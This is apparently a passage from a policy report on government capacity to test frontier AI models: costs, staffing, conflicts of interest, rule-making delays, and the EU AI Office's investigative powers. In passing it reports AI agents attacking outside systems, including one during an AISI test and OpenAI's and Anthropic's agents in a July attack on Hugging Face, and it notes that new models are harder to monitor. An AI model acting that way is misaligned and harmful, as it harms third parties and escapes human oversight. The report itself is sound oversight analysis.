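Computing is still cheap for some tests. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so a dozen runs at that price cost about $2,000. But a November 2025 study found that the cost of running benchmarks on the newest models was growing by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. At those rates, a dozen runs on the newest model would cost $6,000 to $36,000 after one year and $18,000 to $650,000 after two. The top rate probably can't last, but evaluators can't save money by waiting for prices to fall, because they have to test the newest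 models when they appear.

Some tests are already expensive. One mathematics test in 2026 used over $220,000 worth of computing. CAISI's entire appropriation would cover 45 tests at that price, leaving no money for staff to run them.

AISI has priority access to British public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. This helps it do research and test open-weight models, but evaluators normally have to run a closed model on its developer's servers. The developer can supply that computing for free, as OpenAI did for METR. METR used $400,000 in credits for one investigation, which equals 4% of CAISI's yearly appropriation. Free credits save public money, but a tester that relies on them can't easily run more tests than the developer will fund.

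### Why the posts are hard to fill

The pay gap is the most obvious reason the EU's AI Office has trouble hiring AI experts. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but are too low to attract AI experts. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that make it hard to attract people from industry.

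AISI pays more than the usual British pay scales allow by adding a technical allowance, which makes up roughly half of most salaries. At Level 7, the top grade, the base salary is £71,525 and the allowance £73,475, for a total of £145,000. The top grade paid the same total in a 2025 advert, copied on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist - Strategic Awareness*. The base salary has since risen by £2,755 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so total pay for AISI's most senior researchers has not changed.

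Slow hiring also loses some candidates who would accept the pay. The AI Office takes several months to hire, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but in September 2025 the office still had neither an adviser nor a head of its safety unit. It had more than 125 staff that September and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In August 2026 it had about 145.

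The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, which excludes even American or Indian engineers who already live in Brussels. It is also under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, thinks the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the office could hire more people. Many of the best people go to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels.

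AISI's openness to most nationalities probably helps explain why it grew faster, but vetting limits whom it can hire for its most sensitive work. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist - Chem Bio* reproduces an advert for a post researching chemical and biological risks. The post requires Developed Vetting, a high-level security clearance largely limited to UK nationals. The Strategic Awareness post requires a lower clearance, for which applicants need at least two years' residence in Britain. CAISI has a similar problem with classified tests, because American clearances normally go only to citizens. Few people understand both frontier models and biological weapons, and clearance rules further reduce the number each agency can hire.

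### Why some people join anyway

Governments have hired staff from companies that pay more. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google. Governments can offer some things that a company cannot. In its advert, AISI promises access to several developers' models before release, and to records of the models' reasoning from more than one company. A researcher at OpenAI can study OpenAI's models in more depth, but would rarely get to compare them with unreleased models from Anthropic. AISI also offers freedom from product deadlines, chances to publish, and influence on ministers.

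Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to attract people for "tours of duty", a year or two of public service before they go back to industry. Short stints make the pay gap easier to accept, because people give up a large salary only temporarily, but they also increase turnover. A tester who leaves after 18 months takes away knowledge of how the last few models behaved, and the people who know the faults of a test that took five months to build may leave while it is still in use.

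Very high pay in industry may even make it a little easier for governments to recruit. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic's stock market listing is making hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. People that rich can afford to take a government salary, but no one should trust them to test Anthropic's models until they have sold their shares.

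Public bodies also recruit from one another. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people went the other way in 2025. Europe's total capacity doesn't grow when a researcher moves from London to Brussels, so a public body that offers better pay may partly be drawing staff away from another.

### Moving between developers and government

A tester who has worked at a developer knows how its engineers get the best out of a model and where they tend to cut corners, but may also have friends, shares or a future job there. Paul Christiano brought CAISI both this knowledge and a conflict of interest. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, and was CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026. In September he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security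 Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. Raj still described him then as a technology adviser to the US government.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly. None of his stated reasons for joining concerned pay. People who join a government because they worry about AI may leave for the same reason if they decide that a company's board has more influence over what happens.

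He does not mention CAISI in his statement. If he kept a role there, he was advising a government that tests OpenAI while helping to oversee OpenAI's safety; otherwise, CAISI lost one of its best-known researchers. He could withdraw from CAISI's decisions about OpenAI, but that would rule out a large part of the job, because CAISI works with only about five leading developers and often has to compare them. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which requires people outside the companies who can verify them.

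In a similar British case, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal. ARIA does not test models for the government, so the risk is mainly that Anthropic could learn what ARIA's applicants are working on. An AISI evaluator in the same position could reveal what a rival's unreleased models can do.

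CAISI's quick loss of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, suggests that a government could also be too suspicious of people who have worked for developers. A rule against hiring them would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

A ban on going straight back to a developer would reduce the conflict of interest but make tours of duty much less attractive. Someone who served for a year and then had to stay out of the industry for two would give up three years of industry pay. A narrower rule might work better. Recruits would sell their shares, stay out of decisions about a recent employer, and wait a few months before joining a company whose unreleased models they had tested. By then, most of what they knew about those models would be public or out of date.

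### Higher pay and bigger budgets

AISI's allowance suggests that special pay helps. Without it, a Level 5 researcher would earn £58,040, about half the usual total. US agencies can already exceed the ordinary pay ceiling for a few critical posts, up to about $250,000, roughly a cabinet secretary's salary. Congress also lets several financial regulators set their own, higher pay scales. A similar power could help CAISI compete with universities and smaller companies, though it still could not match a million-dollar package. With a budget of $10 million, CAISI would also have to employ fewer people if it raised salaries.

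Congress has discussed two larger budgets. H.R. 9363, the bill that would write CAISI into law, provided $20 million a year when the House science committee approved it. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer gives a different reason for the lower figure: a House rule stops such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

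Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper article from late November, reports that the bill Obernolte hopes to pass before January would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Either the figure has risen since the summer or the article describes his broader draft, which also had $100 million. If the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, so developers may not be the main obstacle to more funding.

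At the cost per head given earlier, $20 million would pay for about 117 people and $100 million for about 580, more than twice AISI's total staff. CAISI could not hire 580 qualified people soon, and much of the larger sum would be better spent on computing, realistic test networks and contractors. Doubling the budget to $20 million is a more modest proposal. CAISI could spend half of the new money on perhaps 30 more people and the other half on tests.

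The AI Office has the same problem of scale. Christoph notes that a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the present safety unit and would take roughly 27 to 35 extra people a year, depending on whether the deadline falls at the start or the end of 2030. The whole office had about 85 staff in December 2024, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), and grew to 145 over the next 20 months, or by about 36 people a year. At that rate it could reach 160 supervisors, but only if nearly all the new staff supervise general-purpose models. The office has also been gaining other duties, and it already had well over 100 responsibilities in 2025.

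Britain's experience supports the view that political will can create capacity. AISI, which was free from ordinary hiring rules, grew from over 150 staff in December 2024 to around 250 in August 2025, even though it had no law to enforce. The AI Office, which had to enforce a law, grew more slowly under stricter hiring rules. European governments could change those rules. However, money and flexible hiring may not overcome the limited supply of specialists. AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and reported "100+" ten months later, which could mean that its growth had slowed.

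A reorganisation can also waste capacity that a government has already paid for. Britain is merging AISI's parent department into a larger one. Lionel Tarassenko warned in the House of Lords that such a change takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. He asked ministers to make sure AISI kept its momentum.

### Charging the developers

In the United States, fees from drug companies cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug programme. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when slow reviews were delaying new medicines, and the FDA agreed to review deadlines in return. In fiscal 2025 a company paid about $4.3 million for the review of a new drug that required clinical data. Kornbluh puts the programme's cost at $2.1 billion a year, 210 times CAISI's budget, though the FDA oversees thousands of products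 and CAISI a few dozen models.

If CAISI had charged $4.3 million for each of its first 40 evaluations, it would have raised $172 million. The actual total would have been lower, because nobody would have paid for its tests of Chinese models. Raising $100 million a year from five developers would cost each of them $20 million a year, which is little for companies of their size. Kornbluh says Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed.

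Fees would make CAISI less dependent on annual votes in Congress and more dependent on the companies it tests. The FDA also depends on fees from companies it regulates, and it renegotiates those fees and its deadlines with the industry every five years. But many companies pay the FDA, and they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. CAISI would have five main payers, any of which can now refuse a test. If payment were voluntary, one unhappy developer could cut CAISI's income by a fifth by refusing to pay. The fee would therefore have to be compulsory and not depend on the test's result or on how quickly CAISI finished. Congress could reduce the fee for small developers, as it does for small drug companies.

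Kornbluh wants a new agency to have its own funding source, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve instead of relying on annual votes in Congress. This avoids dependence on the industry, but Congress can still reduce the funding. In 2025 it almost halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

### Could a small team be enough?

There are far fewer frontier developers than banks or drug companies. If only five or ten developers build the most dangerous models, 40 good people might be enough to supervise them all. CAISI's record gives this argument some support. It completed its 40-odd evaluations on a small fraction of AISI's budget, while DSIT, AISI's parent department, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The counts are not comparable, because one evaluation may take a few days and another several months, but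 they show that a small office can do a lot of testing.

The European Commission promised 200 people by the end of 2025 to enforce the Digital Services Act against roughly two dozen very large platforms and search engines, or about eight for each. The same ratio would give 40 people for five AI developers. However, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by September 2025, and the AI Office has to supervise all of them, including those that don't build frontier models.

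The number of developers is a poor measure of the work, because each developer may release several models a year in several versions, and each model may need separate tests for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A specialist in one of these fields can't easily replace a specialist in another. Eight people assigned to one company would have to cover all four fields while reading its documents, questioning its staff and checking its fixes. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Dagens PS against spending all of the AI Office's enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, since the law covers a wider range of risks.

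In July 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff, but nobody was watching live when an agent began attacking outsiders. This lapse suggests that a small team would first struggle to run long tests safely, keep them up to date and respond to an emergency at the same time. It would need more people or trusted outside testers to do all three. A small office of experts could probably still choose the right questions and spot a weak answer.

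## Release cycles and rule-making cycles

A public office with more staff could test more models at once, but developers would still set its timetable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it raises the top score at all, even within the margin of error, so clearly better models arrived less often.

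Europe's rules have taken years. The table lists each main step in the AI Act with the model that led the index that day, based on scores from a later edition of Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | Leading model (score) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | o1 (142.7) |
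| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | o3-pro (147.5) |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can fine those providers | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, 16 months late | – |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products, 12 months late | – |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. According to The Indian Express, its drafters had things like facial recognition in mind, and legislators had to rework the text to cover general-purpose models. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when legislators adopted the Act, they "couldn't even conceive" of what AI can do now.

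The delayed duties cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, so the delay doesn't directly affect the rules on frontier models, but the reasons for it are still relevant. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EU legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Their amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

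### Two years of progress

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers 24 months after the Act entered into force. One way to estimate how far models advanced in that time is by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's recent data on software tasks, that length doubles about every four months, which would mean roughly 64-fold growth over 24 months. In METR's longer series, which starts in 2019, it doubles about every seven months, which would mean roughly 11-fold growth.

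$$2^{24/4} = 64 \qquad\qquad 2^{24/7} \approx 11$$

At the faster rate, a model that could handle ten-minute tasks in August 2024 would have had a successor that could handle tasks of nearly eleven hours. At the slower rate, the successor could handle tasks of just under two hours. Small changes in the doubling time have a large effect on growth. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks implies 34-fold growth, while the ends of its range, 4.1 and 5.0 months, imply 58-fold and 28-fold.

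The measure has other weaknesses. It is based mostly on software and hacking tasks that a computer can score, and much real work isn't like that. METR counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is too unreliable for most employers but might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. METR and AISI also have too few long tasks, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

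A 64-fold increase in task length does not mean a 64-fold increase in danger. Epoch's index rose from 130 to 162 points over the same two years, and its rise has been roughly linear since September 2024.

How outdated a law becomes depends on what it fixed in advance. A general duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to agents as well as chatbots. The AI Act's exemption for research before release has aged worse, because it was written when a model under test was unlikely to break into another company's systems.

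### How many tests fit

By a generous count, nine models set a new record on Epoch's index between 5 February and 3 September 2026, a period of 210 days. The US executive order asks developers to allow up to 30 days for testing each model. One team that spent 30 days on each of the nine, one after another, would need 270 days.

The count is high because it treats versions released on the same day as separate models. A team that tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each with its "Pro" version would run only seven tests, which would take exactly 210 days. Testing only the best model from each release date would take six tests and 180 days. Two of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, set a record in one edition of the index but fell less than a point short in another.

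Even six tests would fit comfortably only if the releases were evenly spaced, but the last two records came in the first three days of September. A single team would have kept one developer waiting about two months.

Counting only record-setting models also understates the testing work. In Epoch AI's data, 15 models released between 5 February and 2 August scored higher than the best model available in January, though some beat it by less than the margin of error. A regulator that had thought January's best model worth testing would have had good reason to test all 15. That would require 450 days of testing in a 178-day period, so three teams would have to work in parallel. Each team would need its own specialists in fields such as hacking and biology. AISI could probably manage this, and CAISI might with a larger budget, so money can mostly solve the problem of the testing load.

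### When the model changes after the test

Developers often update a model without renaming it, and an update can change its abilities, safeguards or both. AISI's test of a later Mythos Preview checkpoint and ENISA's test of a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had already replaced both raised the question of how long a test result stays valid.

Even a careful outside evaluator can fall months behind a developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's August report, appeared on 5 November and assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By publication, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.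 The company may have heard METR's view earlier, but a regulator relying on the published review would have received the warning nearly four months late.

A rule could require a new test after every substantial change to a model, as Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would. Someone would then have to decide which changes are substantial, and at first only the developer knows what it changed. If a developer makes a substantial change every month and each test takes a month, testing would be continuous.

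Evaluators could do less work by rerunning a fixed set of automated tests on every version and repeating the full evaluation only when the scores change. They would need standing access to each new version, and the tests would miss any kind of failure that nobody had seen before.

### Four different delays

People who say that regulation is too slow for AI may mean any of four delays, which have different causes.

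| Delay | Example | Time taken | Would technical capacity shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | Over three years | Very little |
| Writing the technical standard | First European standard under the Act | Over three years from the Commission's request | Partly |
| Testing one model | Government access under the US order | Up to 30 days | Yes, once the developer gives access |
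| Acting on a finding | Commission's response to the July attack on Hugging Face | Still asking questions in November | A little |

Darren Jones, a British MP who worked on technology policy in government, said in a story in The Indian Express, "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months". Expert staff can help legislators avoid definitions that will soon be out of date, but they can't make a parliament vote sooner.

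Technical standards take a long time to produce, partly because few people can write them and partly because companies and governments have to agree on them. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for such standards in 2023. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has now published the reference to the first one, on quality management. That standard covers how a company organises its work, which is probably easier to agree on than how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

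American agencies have had similar trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still has not settled which incidents companies must report. Better engineers could draft a clearer definition, but the companies that would have to file the reports would still dispute it.

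More capacity mainly shortens the test itself. More staff can run tests in parallel, and a team that already has a test network can start on the first day. But more engineers would not have shortened ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos.

Acting on a finding mostly requires authority and a willingness to use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. By contrast, the US government took only days to restrict Anthropic's models in June. Good evaluators can make a finding harder to dispute, which may save some time.

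Technical capacity therefore helps most with the delay that is usually shortest. That help is still very valuable, because testing has to be repeated for every new model, whereas EU legislators wrote the AI Act once.

### Rules that age more slowly

Some proposals try to avoid the race between model releases and rule-making by regulating the developer instead of each model. A company above a certain size would have to monitor its agents, secure its systems and assess its risks continuously, regardless of which models it released or updated. These duties could also cover models that the public never sees, and would have applied to OpenAI's research systems in July.

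Deciding which companies to cover is difficult. LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with a California expert panel that thresholds based on training compute are better "at present" than thresholds based on the developer, provided they are combined with other criteria. LawAI reasoned that a threshold should be easy to measure and should track risk. A company's size is easy to measure but tracks risk less well, since a small company can build a dangerous model and a large one can build many harmless ones. If the duty falls on the developer, the regulator must also check whether the company's monitoring works, which is no easier than testing a model.

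Whatever threshold a law uses, LawAI calls updating it perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law that never changes may soon stop covering the systems it was written for. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold without a new act of parliament. The code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, can also be revised without a new act. But a revised code can't remove an exemption from the AI Act, and companies don't have to sign it. If officials can easily revise rules, they can also easily weaken them, with less public debate than a new law would get.

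### Deadlines and what happens when officials miss them

In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give technical and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. A deadline like this may achieve little by itself. Forkast reports that June's executive order set a 1 August deadline for a classified benchmarking process, a voluntary disclosure framework and a plan to hire more cyber staff. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's note from the end of August, says the government missed its deadline for a governance framework. Even if the White House had finished its testing framework by then but not published it, developers trying to follow the rules would be little better off than if it were late.

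Kornbluh wants Congress to add default rules that take effect if an agency is late, as it did for hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for various kinds of waste by fixed dates. If the agency missed a date, the law would ban companies from putting that waste in landfills. This gave companies that might otherwise have tried to slow the agency down a reason to want it to finish.

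The effect of a mandatory testing rule depends partly on what happens when a test is late. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests that would let developers release a model if CAISI had not finished in time. It concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test their models. A developer could then benefit from keeping CAISI small. If a late test blocked the release instead, developers would want CAISI to have plenty of staff, much as drug companies accepted fees to speed up FDA reviews. But a government could then stop a company's releases by underfunding CAISI, and delays would hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. Congress could choose a compromise, such as allowing release to a limited group of vetted users until the test is finished.

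Legislators can also move a deadline when it gets close. The Digital Omnibus sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties, regardless of when the standards are ready, and The Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension. After the extension in July 2026, companies may doubt that the new dates will hold.

### Continuous supervision

Supervisors who are already inside a company don't have to negotiate access for each new model. An expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom proposes that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously, according to Kornbluh.

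METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what this would involve. A small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that policymakers find it hard to gauge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

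METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted from public view a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help other companies go faster. That is a serious argument for withholding them from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a government supervisor bound by secrecy. Continuous supervision could shorten the delay before a test and the test itself, but not the delay in acting on a finding.

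### Agencies that use AI

If AI speeds up the companies, it might speed up their regulators too. Nick Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and decide. The economist James Broughel replies that officials' incentives may hold agencies back more than a lack of information does. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he expects that agencies with AI and the same incentives would produce better-looking justifications for the decisions they would have made anyway.

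His main example is how US agencies make rules. An agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant one. Writing an expert comment used to take considerable effort, which showed that the sender cared and probably knew something. With AI, it takes almost none. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated. An agency could use AI to sort the comments, but it might instead start giving all of them less weight, and then people with real knowledge would stop sending them.

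Caputo accepts that incentives matter and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He thinks Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies' reasoning, which would give officials a reason to do better. Both men argue mainly from how institutions work and offer little evidence from agencies that have tried using AI.

For frontier models, AI would probably help agencies most in testing, where it can write tasks and search transcripts too long for people to read. But an agency would then rely on a model from one of the companies it supervises, and METR's trouble with its AI assistant in the Hugging Face investigation shows the risk. AI would also do little to speed up the slowest steps, which are slow because people disagree.

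### Will the gap close or widen?

Governments could have avoided much of Europe's delay through better planning, without having to predict what AI would do. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise on frontier models, but its 60 members were not in place until June 2026, almost two years after the Act took effect. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, told reporters that officials had aimed "to pass the law and think about implementation later".

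The EU has also shown that it can move faster. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform, Help Net Security reports. Less than a year later, by 2 December, a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent was in force, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The ban was part of the same law that postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission also brought forward a plan for industrial AI from March 2027 to November 2026 because of the pace of AI, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). The ban is better evidence of speed than the plan, which is not binding, but almost everyone agreed on the harm and nobody needed a new way to measure it.

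The case that the gap will widen rests on AI speeding up AI research. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If the whole industry sped up by the same factor and released models 1.9 times as often, the median lead on Epoch's index would fall from about 49 days to 26, which is shorter than a 30-day test.

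That condition is far from certain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. At 1.4, the median lead would be 35 days. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch's own index, which covers released models from many companies, was still growing steadily at 14 points a year in September 2026, with no obvious sign of a doubling.

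The two sets of data may differ because METR could see models that the public could not. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff were already using its most capable internal model in their research. Companies may also release models less often as the models become more dangerous, while continuing to use them internally. An office could then test every model within 30 days of being offered it, and appear to be keeping up with the industry, without ever receiving the models that do the most to speed up research.

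## How the EU AI Office can investigate and sanction a developer

The EU's AI Office can examine a model without waiting for its developer to offer it. It can escalate from questions to tests, orders and fines, but by early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. The cases that had gone furthest concerned attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that summer.

### What can start a case

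A case may start when a developer reports its own incident. Providers of models with systemic risk must tell the Commission about serious incidents, and by 31 July both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on their agents' attacks, according to The Financial Express. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her view that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

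A complaint can also start a case. According to Mondaq, businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products have a legal right to complain to the Office about the model's developer. Such a business can tell when the technical documents it received are incomplete, but it is unlikely to know how the developer tests unreleased models. An employee of the developer might know, and could report problems through the Office's whistleblower tool.

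Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the Act's 60-member scientific panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 would have to agree. Getting their agreement could take too long in an emergency. The panel cannot demand a developer's records, but it can ask the Commission to request them.

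At this stage the developer has no decision to contest, but the Office needs people who can tell a serious warning from a trivial one.

### The Code of Practice as a yardstick

The AI Act requires frontier developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It states these duties in broad terms, without specifying how many tests are enough or how strong a sandbox must be.

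The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Christoph, and the news site Arab48 adds Microsoft. A company that signs tells the Office in advance how it will meet its duties, so the Office can compare its actions with its promises.

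The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so a signatory that departs from the Code could argue that it met its legal duty some other way. The Commission must still take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the size of a fine.

Meta is the best-known developer that had not signed the Code when Christoph wrote in May 2026. The Office must still judge whether the methods such a company chose meet the Act. The obvious approach is to compare each method with the Code and ask whether any difference leaves a risk uncovered, which takes more expertise than checking that a signatory did what it promised. Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and must give more detailed answers. Refusing to sign therefore makes more work for both the company and the Office, and the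 Office has fewer people to spare.

A company that has not signed the Code could also dispute which duties the Act contains. Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models. Arab48's summary of the Commission's guidelines mentions evaluations and adversarial testing, but no requirement that outsiders carry them out. If the requirement comes only from the Code, it would be hard to enforce against Meta.

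### Requesting information

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission sent its first requests in August 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Mondaq gives 29 August, while the lawyer Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler also represents AI providers before the Office, so he may have seen the letters.

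The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

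Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Virkkunen said the request had gone to "all the main" AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with what she told Euractiv.

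The other set went to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and concerned copyright and training data. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained a model on, and the Commission wrote to companies that had not published one or had not answered its informal questions. This was a much easier place for a small office to begin, because noticing a missing summary doesn't take an engineer, as judging the security of a sandbox does.

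All the companies replied to the request about safety, and the Commission was still analysing their answers in November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November, 74 days after the first requests, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Uuk mentions another question, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

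These are good questions, but most did not depend on the answers to the August letters. The Office could have asked in August how many incidents there had been in Europe, and may have done so informally. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient before it sent its formal requests.

A developer can ask for more time or argue that a question goes beyond what the Commission needs to assess compliance. It is less clear whether a developer can safely ignore a first request. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not lie in reply, and Mondaq describes the same rule for requests about AI systems, the products built on models. For models, however, the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request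 under Article 91. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a developer for not replying. The companies replied to the August letters, so the question has not had to be settled.

The harder technical task is to notice what a reply leaves out, as METR found with OpenAI's transcripts.

### Evaluating the model

The Office may evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92 requires it to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may use outside experts.

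The detailed rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission may also require it to switch off any logging that would record the tests, since the developer could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

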